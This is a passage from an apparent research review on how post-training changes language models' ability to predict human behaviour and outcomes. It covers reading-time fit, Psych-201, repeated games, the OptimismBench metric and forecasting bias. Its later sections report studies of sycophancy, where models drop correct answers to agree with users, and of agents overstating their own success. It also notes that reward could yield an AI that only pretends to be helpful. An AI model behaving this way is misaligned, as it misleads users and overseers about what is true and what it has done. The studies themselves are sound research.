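Li and colleagues argue that a network of limited size can't fully avoid the trade-off, because acting toward a goal requires little uncertainty about what comes next, while predicting other people's documents requires keeping the real uncertainty. This argument seems strongest when the model can't tell whether it is continuing someone else's document or writing its own answer, and they point out that prompts rarely make this fully clear. But a network that could tell might make broad predictions when continuing a document and narrow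 ones when writing its own answer, and their experiments don't rule that out.

### Reading times

People read surprising words more slowly, so psychologists use language models' surprisal to predict reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 26 models on eye-tracking data for the newspaper text and on the stories, which people read one word at a time by pressing a key. They measured how much a model's surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already used word length and frequency. These are the results for the newspaper text:

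| Model | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, post-trained | Fit to reading times, base | Fit to reading times, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76 | 153 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75 | 123 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 112 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 98 | 132 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 78 | 93 | 8.5 | 9.1 |

Post-training improved the fit for three of these five models, and for all five on the stories. The post-trained GPT-3.5 models fit worse than GPT-3 on both datasets. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that post-training often hurts, but they also rely on two entropy-based measures, on which Llama 2 got worse more consistently.

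*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that larger models with lower perplexity predict reading times less well, partly because they have memorized names and phrases that slow people down. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans. Post-training raises perplexity, but Kuribayashi and colleagues found that it usually improves the fit to human readers less than that rise would predict. Post-trained models fell below the trend for base models of equal perplexity in 32 of 34 cases.

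*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on how long people pause at sentences that mislead them at first, such as "the horse raced past the barn fell". The tuned models then predicted reading times better on ordinary text as well, even though the smallest model got worse at predicting the text of one corpus, where its perplexity rose from 53 to 80. How well a model predicts reading times is therefore weak evidence about whether post-training has damaged its predictive distribution.

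### Psych-201

The largest study of behavior is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript describes one person's whole session in words, including the instructions, what the person saw and which keys they pressed. In one experiment, people judged whether compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. A model reads the session up to each response and assigns probabilities to what the person will do next. The researchers then average the surprisal of the actual responses.

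Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models. They report each difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The post-trained models assigned lower probability to human responses, with an average d of 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for vision training. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

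These effects are small, since even a d of 0.2 usually counts as small. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.14 means that the reasoning model would predict a random participant's responses worse than the base model would predict another random participant's only 54% of the time. But people differ a lot in how predictable they are, which probably inflates the standard deviation and makes a consistent drop in predictive accuracy look small.

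One possible explanation is that post-trained models are too deterministic. Suppose 70% of people press the left key. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.61 nats, and one that gives it 0.95 has a log loss of 0.93 nats. Both predict "left", so both are right 70% of the time. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, accuracy would stay the same. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on the experiments with discrete choices, so the post-trained models must sometimes favor a different response. The drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the total loss comes from sharpening, but adjusting each model's temperature before comparing them would give an estimate.

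The gap has grown in newer versions of Qwen. For instruction-tuned models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. This suggests that changes in post-training are responsible, but these models all come from one developer, and other developers may have made different changes.

The gap also depends on the kind of experiment. It averaged 0.18 in psycholinguistics, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that reasoning training replaces them with correct answers.

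Many researchers try to make models more human-like by giving them a persona. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's real age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. This changed the predictions very little, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. It didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. The same held for base and instruction-tuned models, so post-training can't be the main reason that personas fail to predict individuals. The transcript may already reveal most of what a persona could add.

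### Repeated games

Much larger differences appear when people play games over several rounds. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families on 10,050 human decisions. In a bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In a persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale. The decisions also came from a price negotiation and from ten-round games of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or Battle of the Sexes, in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

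For each decision, the researchers read the probabilities of the possible choices directly from the model. They scored a model by the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. They left out a pair of models if either one put less than 80% of its probability on valid choices, or if both had correlations below 0.3. They also ran the same comparison on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries:

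| Setting | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games. The comparisons aren't independent, because many of the models are related and all of them predict the same people, so the reported p-value (below $10^{-40}$) is too low. But the base models' advantage appeared in all 23 families. It also grew with model size, from a median difference in correlation of 0.22 for the smallest models in the bargaining games to 0.36 for the largest.

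Prompt format doesn't explain the result. In the main comparison, the base models received plain text and the post-trained models received their usual chat template. The base models still won five times as often when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat template. Rewording the prompt also made little difference. When one version asked the models to predict what a human would do, the base models won 105 to 3.

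The pattern reverses when there is no history to predict from. Post-trained models won 4.1 to 1 on 2,416 one-shot games, with a majority in each of the 12 types of game, and 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 lottery problems. They also won in the first round of the repeated games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, the base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 respectively. Post-training therefore can't have simply damaged the models' general ability to predict people.

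### Why the advantage reverses

Shapira and colleagues think post-trained models predict what people approve of rather than what people do. Graders prefer cooperative, fair and appropriate answers, so tilting a model toward reward makes it give less probability to bluffing, retaliation and grudges. This does little harm to its predictions when people behave as they are supposed to, but these behaviors matter more once players have a history with each other. As evidence, the researchers compare the models with Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In one-shot games, the correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for people's choices, and averaged 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions.

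This supports only part of their explanation, because the equilibrium isn't always what people approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for each player to betray the other. Being closer to equilibrium suggests that the models learned textbook answers, perhaps from training on problems with correct solutions, rather than learning to expect kindness. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that one-shot games are common in training text.

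Another explanation is that post-trained models adjust too little to the information in their prompts. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether models could use examples in a prompt to predict something new, such as how a particular person would answer the next survey question. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, where examples mainly draw out what a model has already learned, post-training raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create strong priors that examples can't easily override.

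The earlier rounds of a game are examples of how one person plays. A model that sticks to its first expectation could do well in round one and then fall behind, whether it expected people to be generous or ruthless. Its predictions would resist evidence, as Klein says predictions must to drive action. Both explanations could be true, but they predict different errors. If approval is the main cause, post-trained models should mostly overestimate cooperation. If the models resist evidence, they should also underestimate cooperation when a player is unusually cooperative. The correlations don't show whether the models overestimate or underestimate cooperation.

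The results on lotteries seem to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice. Part of the reason may be that Psych-201 includes the history of whole sessions, whereas the lottery problems stood alone. The scores also differ, because Psych-201's measure penalizes overconfidence that correlation does not penalize. Suppose 40%, 60% and 80% of people choose the first option in three lotteries, and a model predicts 5%, 50% and 95%. The correlation is perfect, but the model's log loss is 1.23 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by always predicting 50%.

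History may also explain why the gap in Psych-201 is so small for economic games. The dataset includes both the repeated matrix games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used. If post-training has opposite effects on the two, those effects would partly cancel in the average.

### When people agree

Post-trained models can also predict the results of surveys and experiments better than base models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets on topics such as moral dilemmas, political opinions and risky choices, and asked 45 models to predict what share of a group of people would choose each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than giving every answer the same probability. The post-trained Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.6 and its base version scored 13.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is also post-trained, had the highest score of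 all the models, 40.8. Among models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, however, base models tended to do better.

The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 pairs of models, it raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as answers became more varied and turned into a loss when their entropy exceeded about 80% of the maximum, which for two options is a split of about 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training improved scores by 6.5 points through a direct effect, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by making the predictions less varied. The reduced variety fits the theory that reward tilting concentrates probability on a few outputs.

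Hu and colleagues measured base and post-trained models differently, which may explain why their overall result is the opposite of the one in Psych-201. They read token probabilities from the base models, as Binz and colleagues did for every model, but asked the post-trained models to write a percentage for each answer. The written percentages were substantially more accurate than the same models' token probabilities. So a post-trained model's token probabilities can predict people poorly even when its written percentages are fairly accurate. Researchers who simulate survey participants by sampling answers, rather than asking for percentages, rely on the token probabilities.

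### Preferences and other training

None of these behavioral studies separates the effects of preference fine-tuning from those of other post-training. The same is true of the Llama comparison in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a forecasting study. Meta doesn't release checkpoints from between post-training stages, so the results reflect the combined effects of preference training, instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on formats.

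The studies of text give some clues about which stages of post-training make prediction worse. Falcon's developers tuned it on example answers without reinforcement learning, and in Kuribayashi and colleagues' tests the tuned versions still predicted text worse by 0.2 to 0.4 bits per word. Llama 2 Chat lost more, but Falcon's results show that imitation training can worsen prediction without optimization for preferences.

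*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the stages directly in OLMo 2, using the branching factor, which estimates how many plausible continuations a model has at each step. Here are the reductions at each stage:

| Model | After imitation training | After direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Both stages narrowed the output, but imitation contributed more in the smaller model and preference training contributed more in the larger one. A narrower output isn't necessarily a worse prediction of people, so this is only indirect evidence about the behavioral results. As with calibration, we shouldn't attribute the whole loss to preference training.

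The paired comparisons of behavior also cover only models with public weights, so we don't know how much closed models such as Claude or GPT lost in post-training. A strong closed model may still predict people better than any available base model, because larger and more knowledgeable models generally scored higher on SimBench.

### Training on human choices

Further training can also make a model better at predicting human behavior. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned with log loss to predict participants' responses in Psych-101, an earlier and smaller collection of experiments than Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues tested it in 2026 on new tasks from Psych-201, it gave human responses higher probability than the base model did, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The true average could plausibly be anywhere from about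 0.1 to 0.5. The estimated gain is about twice as large as the loss from reasoning training.

The training objective therefore matters more than whether a model has had further training. Centaur keeps the direction of fit of pretraining because its developers trained it to match what people did rather than what graders like.

Critics doubt that Centaur uses the experiments the way people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls for carefully examining the training data before interpreting such a model's performance. Other researchers have found that a Centaur-style model keeps most of its accuracy when given only a participant's earlier choices, which suggests that it may just continue patterns such as "left, left, right".

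Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using smaller models trained on the same data. They replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback participants received with generic placeholders, but kept the earlier choices. This removed 76% of what the models had gained from training and left them performing below chance. So the models do use the content of the experiments, at least in the kinds of task they were trained on.

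Oh and Gobet also found that the improvement carries over only partly to new experiments. On new participants in familiar experiments, all fourteen of their tuned models predicted better than the best untuned model, Qwen3 14B. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of them did. Beating Qwen3 14B is a harder test than the one for Centaur, since most of their tuned models are much smaller. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, better than its base model but below the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur was better at preserving disagreement, while instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agree.

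Sorensen and colleagues tried the same approach on a wider range of data. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on many examples from sources where answers vary, such as different people's opinions or random draws from a distribution. On new free-text tasks, the tuned model matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons, beat it in four and did worse in one. Neither method trains a model to be a general assistant, though, so these results don't show that one model can be a good assistant and still predict people as well as a base model does.

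## Tests for optimism about favorable outcomes

If preferences work as prior beliefs, training a model toward people's preferences should make it overestimate the probability of pleasant outcomes. Calibration error can't reveal this because it ignores the direction of a model's mistakes. Several studies have looked at the direction, but they don't all define optimism the same way.

### What counts as optimism

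Suppose a passenger asks a model whether a flight will leave on time. The true chance is 30%, but the model says 76%. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Optimism about the world. The model overrates outcomes that are good for the people involved, so it would also underrate the chance of a delay.
- Pleasing graders. The model gives the kind of answer that graders scored highly in training, whether or not it is good news.
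- Agreeing with the user. The passenger said the flight would be on time, and the model would have given a lower number if the passenger had expected a delay.

The tilting formula directly predicts only that a model will overrate answers that graders like. It therefore predicts optimism about the world if graders favor good news, and agreement with the user if they favor answers that match the user's opinion. Graders of medical advice might prefer warnings, in which case it predicts pessimism.

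Active inference doesn't always predict optimism about the world either. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) calls the theory wishful in a neutral sense, since an agent acts to bring about whatever it expects, which could be something bad. In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) distinguish the generic optimism of agents that plan to get what they prefer from the bias that psychologists study, which is overestimating the chance of good outcomes and underestimating that of bad ones. They model the psychological bias by changing the probabilities of observations in each state, and say that preferences alone don't capture it. In one example, an optimist expects to catch a fish in a polluted river where all the fish have died. Only the older version of active inference, in which the preference is also the forecast, clearly predicts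 this kind of optimism.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested language models on 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, home life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material but finds some topics less familiar. The researchers asked each model how likely the student was to pass and, separately, how likely the student was not to pass. The two answers should add up to 100%. The benchmark's score, called Skew, is

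$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \big(100 - P(\text{failure})\big),$$

averaged over the scenarios. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic, although the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. As a control, the researchers used 15 questions that stated the answer or made it easy to calculate, such as the chance of admission to a program that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model gave the right figure, so the average Skew was zero. The deviations therefore appear only when a model has to estimate a probability itself.

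The sign of the score was stable in the models that Cho and Koshiyama tested with different prompts and temperatures. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias reduced its Skew by only about a third. Scores varied much more between models (standard deviation 7.2 points) than between languages (1.5 points).

### What Skew measures

Cho and Koshiyama introduce the method with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The formula gives a skew of 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which counts as pessimistic, even though the probability assigned to success is more than four times the probability assigned to failure. Swapping the two probabilities would also give −15. Skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so it can't show which outcome was given the higher probability.

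In the flight example, Skew misses real optimism and makes a model that answers "yes" to everything look extremely optimistic. If fine-tuning rewards good news, the model gives a probability of 76% for an on-time departure and 24% for a delay, and its Skew is zero, a perfect score. If fine-tuning rewards "yes" regardless of the question, the model gives 76% for an on-time departure and 95% for a delay, and its Skew is +71.

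Cho and Koshiyama report the average answers to both questions for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages the success estimate with 100 minus the failure estimate, which cancels any tendency to shift both answers up or down by the same amount.

| Model | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Skew | Balanced estimate of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
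| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rate failure as more likely than success. Haiku and Sonnet have nearly the same balanced estimate, though the benchmark gives them opposite labels. We can't say whether any of these estimates is too high, because the scenarios are invented and have no true outcomes.

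Cho and Koshiyama partly recognize the problem. They attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to the model inflating both answers rather than to directional optimism, but still count the model among the 14 optimistic ones.

Skew seems closer to a measure of acquiescence bias, the tendency to endorse whatever a question asserts. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned toward "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no". These results fit a mixture of positive and negative Skews, although the studies used yes-or-no answers, not percentages.

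In a pilot with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to other ratings. The models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, and how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were. Skew was negative for six of the seven models on recommendations and positive for all seven on significance. The researchers interpret the negative skew as caution and the positive skew as optimism. But an opportunity and a risk can both be very significant, so those two ratings need not add up to 100.

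### Base and chat versions

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their chat versions:

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
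| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the Skew score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. If Skew measured optimism, these results would refute the simple prediction that post-training always makes models more optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's developers gave more weight to truthfulness in their rewards and Llama's gave more to helpfulness. But the developers' post-training methods differ in many other ways, and outsiders don't know all of them. Models in the same family tend to share a method, so the nine pairs are closer to two independent observations than to nine.

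The two Llama 3.1 base models answered in a readable format only 58–63% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%, which makes the Mistral comparison nearly useless. But unreadable answers don't explain the Llama pattern, because the Llama 3.2 base models gave readable answers at least 91% of the time and their scores rose even more.

The bigger problem is still the score, because Skew wouldn't change if fine-tuning moved 20 points of probability from failure to success. Post-training changes how coherently models answer opposite questions, in a direction that seems to depend on the developer. Gemma's chat version gave success and failure a combined probability of 136% on average, up from 82.5% in the base model. For Qwen3 14B, the total fell from 116% to almost exactly 100%. Post-training moved the average total closer to 100% in five pairs and further away in six.

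Cho and Koshiyama released the models' answers, so other researchers could calculate balanced estimates for each pair. Those estimates would show whether post-training moved forecasts toward success, but not whether the new forecasts were too optimistic, since the base model might have been too pessimistic.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

A better test would use questions with known answers, some about outcomes that people want and some about outcomes they don't. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, did this for human bettors on the prediction market Manifold, using 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. "Yes" outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events. But bettors didn't overprice outcomes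 that the person wouldn't want, such as relapsing or falling ill. A general bias toward "yes" would have affected both kinds of question. The overpricing may not be wishful thinking, however, because bettors can infer the person's plans from a question about a goal and may give those plans too much weight.

Studies that make the same comparison for language models are hard to find. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, all three overestimated the probability of "yes", GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude Sonnet by 7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14. But "yes" could mean a good outcome, such as a cure, or a bad one, such as a war, and Spiro didn't separate the two. Ignorance could also produce this error. If 38% of the questions resolved "yes", a model that always gave 50% would be 12 points too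 high.

Other studies cover only one kind of outcome:

- Agents' own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents how likely they were to complete a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Asking them to look for bugs gave the best calibration, which suggests that they were partly just failing to notice their mistakes.
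- Stock prices. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) found that ChatGPT's expected returns were higher than both past averages and the returns that followed. Yet its forecasts for bad cases were worse than the historical record, which isn't what simple optimism predicts.
- Buy and sell calls. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. These are recommendations without probabilities, and the unanimous calls were right somewhat more often than the stocks rose in general.
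- Medical complications. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a model with intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The model slightly overestimated the risk in later phases and called patients low-risk less often than the specialists did.

The medical result counts against a general bias toward good news, but it would fit a model that learned to be cautious about health. Both the medical result and Spiro's results would also fit a model that gives too much probability to whatever outcome it is asked about.

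Optimism could also come from pretraining. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models overestimate the success of experiments because scientists mostly publish positive results. It proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their predictions with what happened. If this explanation is right, base models should also be too optimistic, so the experiment would need to include them to test whether preference fine-tuning contributes to the optimism.

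Researchers could separate optimism from a bias toward "yes" by testing both desirable and undesirable outcomes. Suppose a model overestimates the probability of desirable events by 12 points and of undesirable ones by 4. If a bias toward "yes" adds the same amount to both, it accounts for 8 points, the average of the two errors. Optimism then adds 4 points for desirable events and subtracts 4 for undesirable ones. Repeating the calculation on the base model would show how much of the optimism came from post-training.

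### Agreement without belief

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as changing an answer because the user stated a belief, rather than as agreement in general. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates the difference with arithmetic. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model gives the same answer, it is genuinely agreeing, even if it also praises the question. If the user says 5, repeating that answer would be sycophantic.

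On OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama found that Skew changed by less than two points when the scenario was about "you" or a friend instead of a stranger. This rules out sycophancy less thoroughly than they suggest, because the user still hadn't stated a belief for the model to agree with.

A model can reasonably shift its forecast of an uncertain event somewhat toward the user's opinion. Suppose passengers predict an on-time departure before 80% of punctual flights and 60% of late ones. A model that initially gives a 30% chance of an on-time departure should move to 36% given this prediction. If it moves to 76%, the extra 40 points are a mistake, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the model gave the prediction too much weight as evidence or gave the answer the passenger wanted to hear.

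*BrokenMath* (2025) tried to determine whether models, which often attempt to prove false theorems when asked, believe the theorems or just follow the prompt. The researchers told Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. They conclude that the model follows the prompt rather than a sincere belief in the false theorem. The result does show that the model has no firm belief in the false version, but it may have no firm belief in the true version either, or it may accept whatever the prompt says.

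Reward tilting explains sycophancy only if graders favor it, and some favor it more than others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took replies to users who had expressed an opinion and rewrote them to be more agreeable. People preferred the more sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as graders preferred it about 75–85% of the time. Reward models preferred it about as often as people did, though they often disagreed with people about individual replies. Training on a language model's judgments may therefore create more pressure toward agreement than training on human ones. The rewritten replies included a lot of flattery, so graders may have partly preferred the praise rather than the agreement.

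Evidence from inside models suggests that sycophancy can arise in more than one way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that an opinion stated in the prompt affects the network's processing early and biases which answer it retrieves. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different components suppress the correct answer the model first gave. The first process looks more like a change of belief, and the second more like giving up a correct answer under pressure.

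*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that the activations of reasoning models predict how strongly the models lean toward a user's wrong answer. It also suggests that the models suppress the correct answer. In the Qwen models, however, the wording of the reasoning was often about as informative as the activations, so the evidence for a hidden process is weaker in those models.

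## Whether the original beliefs survive inside the model

Suppose a base model gives the stormy-day flight a 30% chance of leaving on time, and the fine-tuned version gives it 76%. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the original estimate, or it may have left that estimate in the network and changed only the answer. A third possibility is that the answer is no longer an estimate of the flight's chances, because the tuned model now predicts what a well-liked assistant would write.

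### A predictor of something else

A final objection to much of the evidence on calibration and prediction is that a tuned model may be predicting something different from its base version, rather than predicting the same thing less well. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in a series of posts based on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a version of this view the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. It holds that the tuned model predicts pretraining text under some condition, such as "this is a very helpful AI". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain-language account of the same idea, says that a user is in effect talking to a character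 in an AI-generated story.

The objection works only if the model's beliefs are about something that exists apart from the model. Every model is perfectly calibrated about text sampled from its own distribution. For example, a model that writes "yes" 76% of the time also gives "yes" a probability of 76%. Replies written by other assistants would be a fairer subject, but tuned models predict those worse than base models do.

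It is also hard to tell which condition the training has imposed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that rewarding helpfulness could lead the model to predict either a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would earn the same reward.

This doesn't help the passenger, who wanted to know about the flight, but it suggests a test. If only the subject has changed, we should be able to change it back by asking the model to continue an airport's departure log or to say what share of such flights leave on time.

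| Explanation | Asked to predict another source | Inside the network | After brief retraining on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost belief | Still distorted | No trace of the 30% | Has to learn the estimate again |
| Hidden belief | Often still distorted | The 30% is recoverable | Recovers quickly |
| Changed subject | Returns to 30% | The 30% is recoverable | Needs little or no retraining |

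### Describing the source

Sorensen and colleagues ran something close to this test. They described a source to each model, such as a survey or a series of random draws, and compared the model's probabilities with the real distribution using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The post-trained models were further from the real distribution than their base versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. The average divergence was 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for post-trained ones.

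Giving the models examples didn't reliably solve the problem either. In one task, the models saw a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. Gemma 3 12B's expected calibration error rose from 0.015 to 0.223 after post-training. Gemma and Qwen got worse on all five tasks of this kind, although Llama improved on four.

These results count against the pure form of the changed-subject objection, as does the failure of personas to improve predictions in Psych-201. A defender could reply that the tuned model is now predicting how an assistant would imitate a survey respondent. That may be true, but if every failed prediction can be redescribed as a successful prediction of an assistant, no result could count against the objection. The claim that people leave dark rooms because they expect to has the same problem.

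### Asking for several answers at once

Another kind of prompt works better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for several answers and a probability for each. A typical prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities.

They explain the narrowing of tuned models partly by typicality bias, people's preference for familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the one that a base model found more probable as more helpful. Suppose the reward therefore includes $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$ on top of the answer's real merit, $r(y)$. The tilting formula then becomes

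$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is 3. Two equally good answers with base probabilities of 60% and 40% become 77% and 23%. Anyone who knew the exponent could take cube roots and renormalize to get 60% and 40% back. This kind of narrowing therefore changes the base distribution but leaves it recoverable, at least until the rarer answer becomes too improbable to measure.

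Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one joke, but gives the most typical distribution when asked for a distribution, which should resemble what it learned in pretraining. They tested this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the stated probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies of state names in a large pretraining corpus. When asked directly for a state, models kept giving a few answers, such as California and Texas.

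They also measured the diversity of poems at each training stage of Tulu 3 70B, using one minus the average similarity between poems. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after direct preference optimization. Asking the model for several poems with their probabilities kept the score around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

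Diversity is weaker evidence than the state frequencies, since a model could write varied poems without recovering the base model's probabilities for them. A simulation of people deciding how much to give to charity is more informative. Asking the model for several replies with their probabilities brought the simulated donations closer to the real ones, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the original conversations.

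The stated probabilities may not be necessary for variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all the answers. On simple questions, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the valid ones when it was asked for all of them, and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92% and 89%, respectively. Coverage doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are right, so these figures don't contradict the result on US states.

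*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 models from the Olmo 3 family and traced the loss of diversity to the weights, not to the format of written-out reasoning. But a distribution that reward has tilted is also stored in the weights, so this finding doesn't establish that the wider distribution is gone.

The prompts that worked and those that failed differ mainly in the form of the answer. Sorensen and colleagues named the source and read the probabilities of single answers, which stayed too concentrated. Zhang and colleagues succeeded by having the model write out a distribution. Similarly, in SimBench, post-trained models' written percentages predicted people better than their token probabilities did. If only the form of the answer differs and the subject is the same, a hidden belief seems a better explanation than a changed subject.

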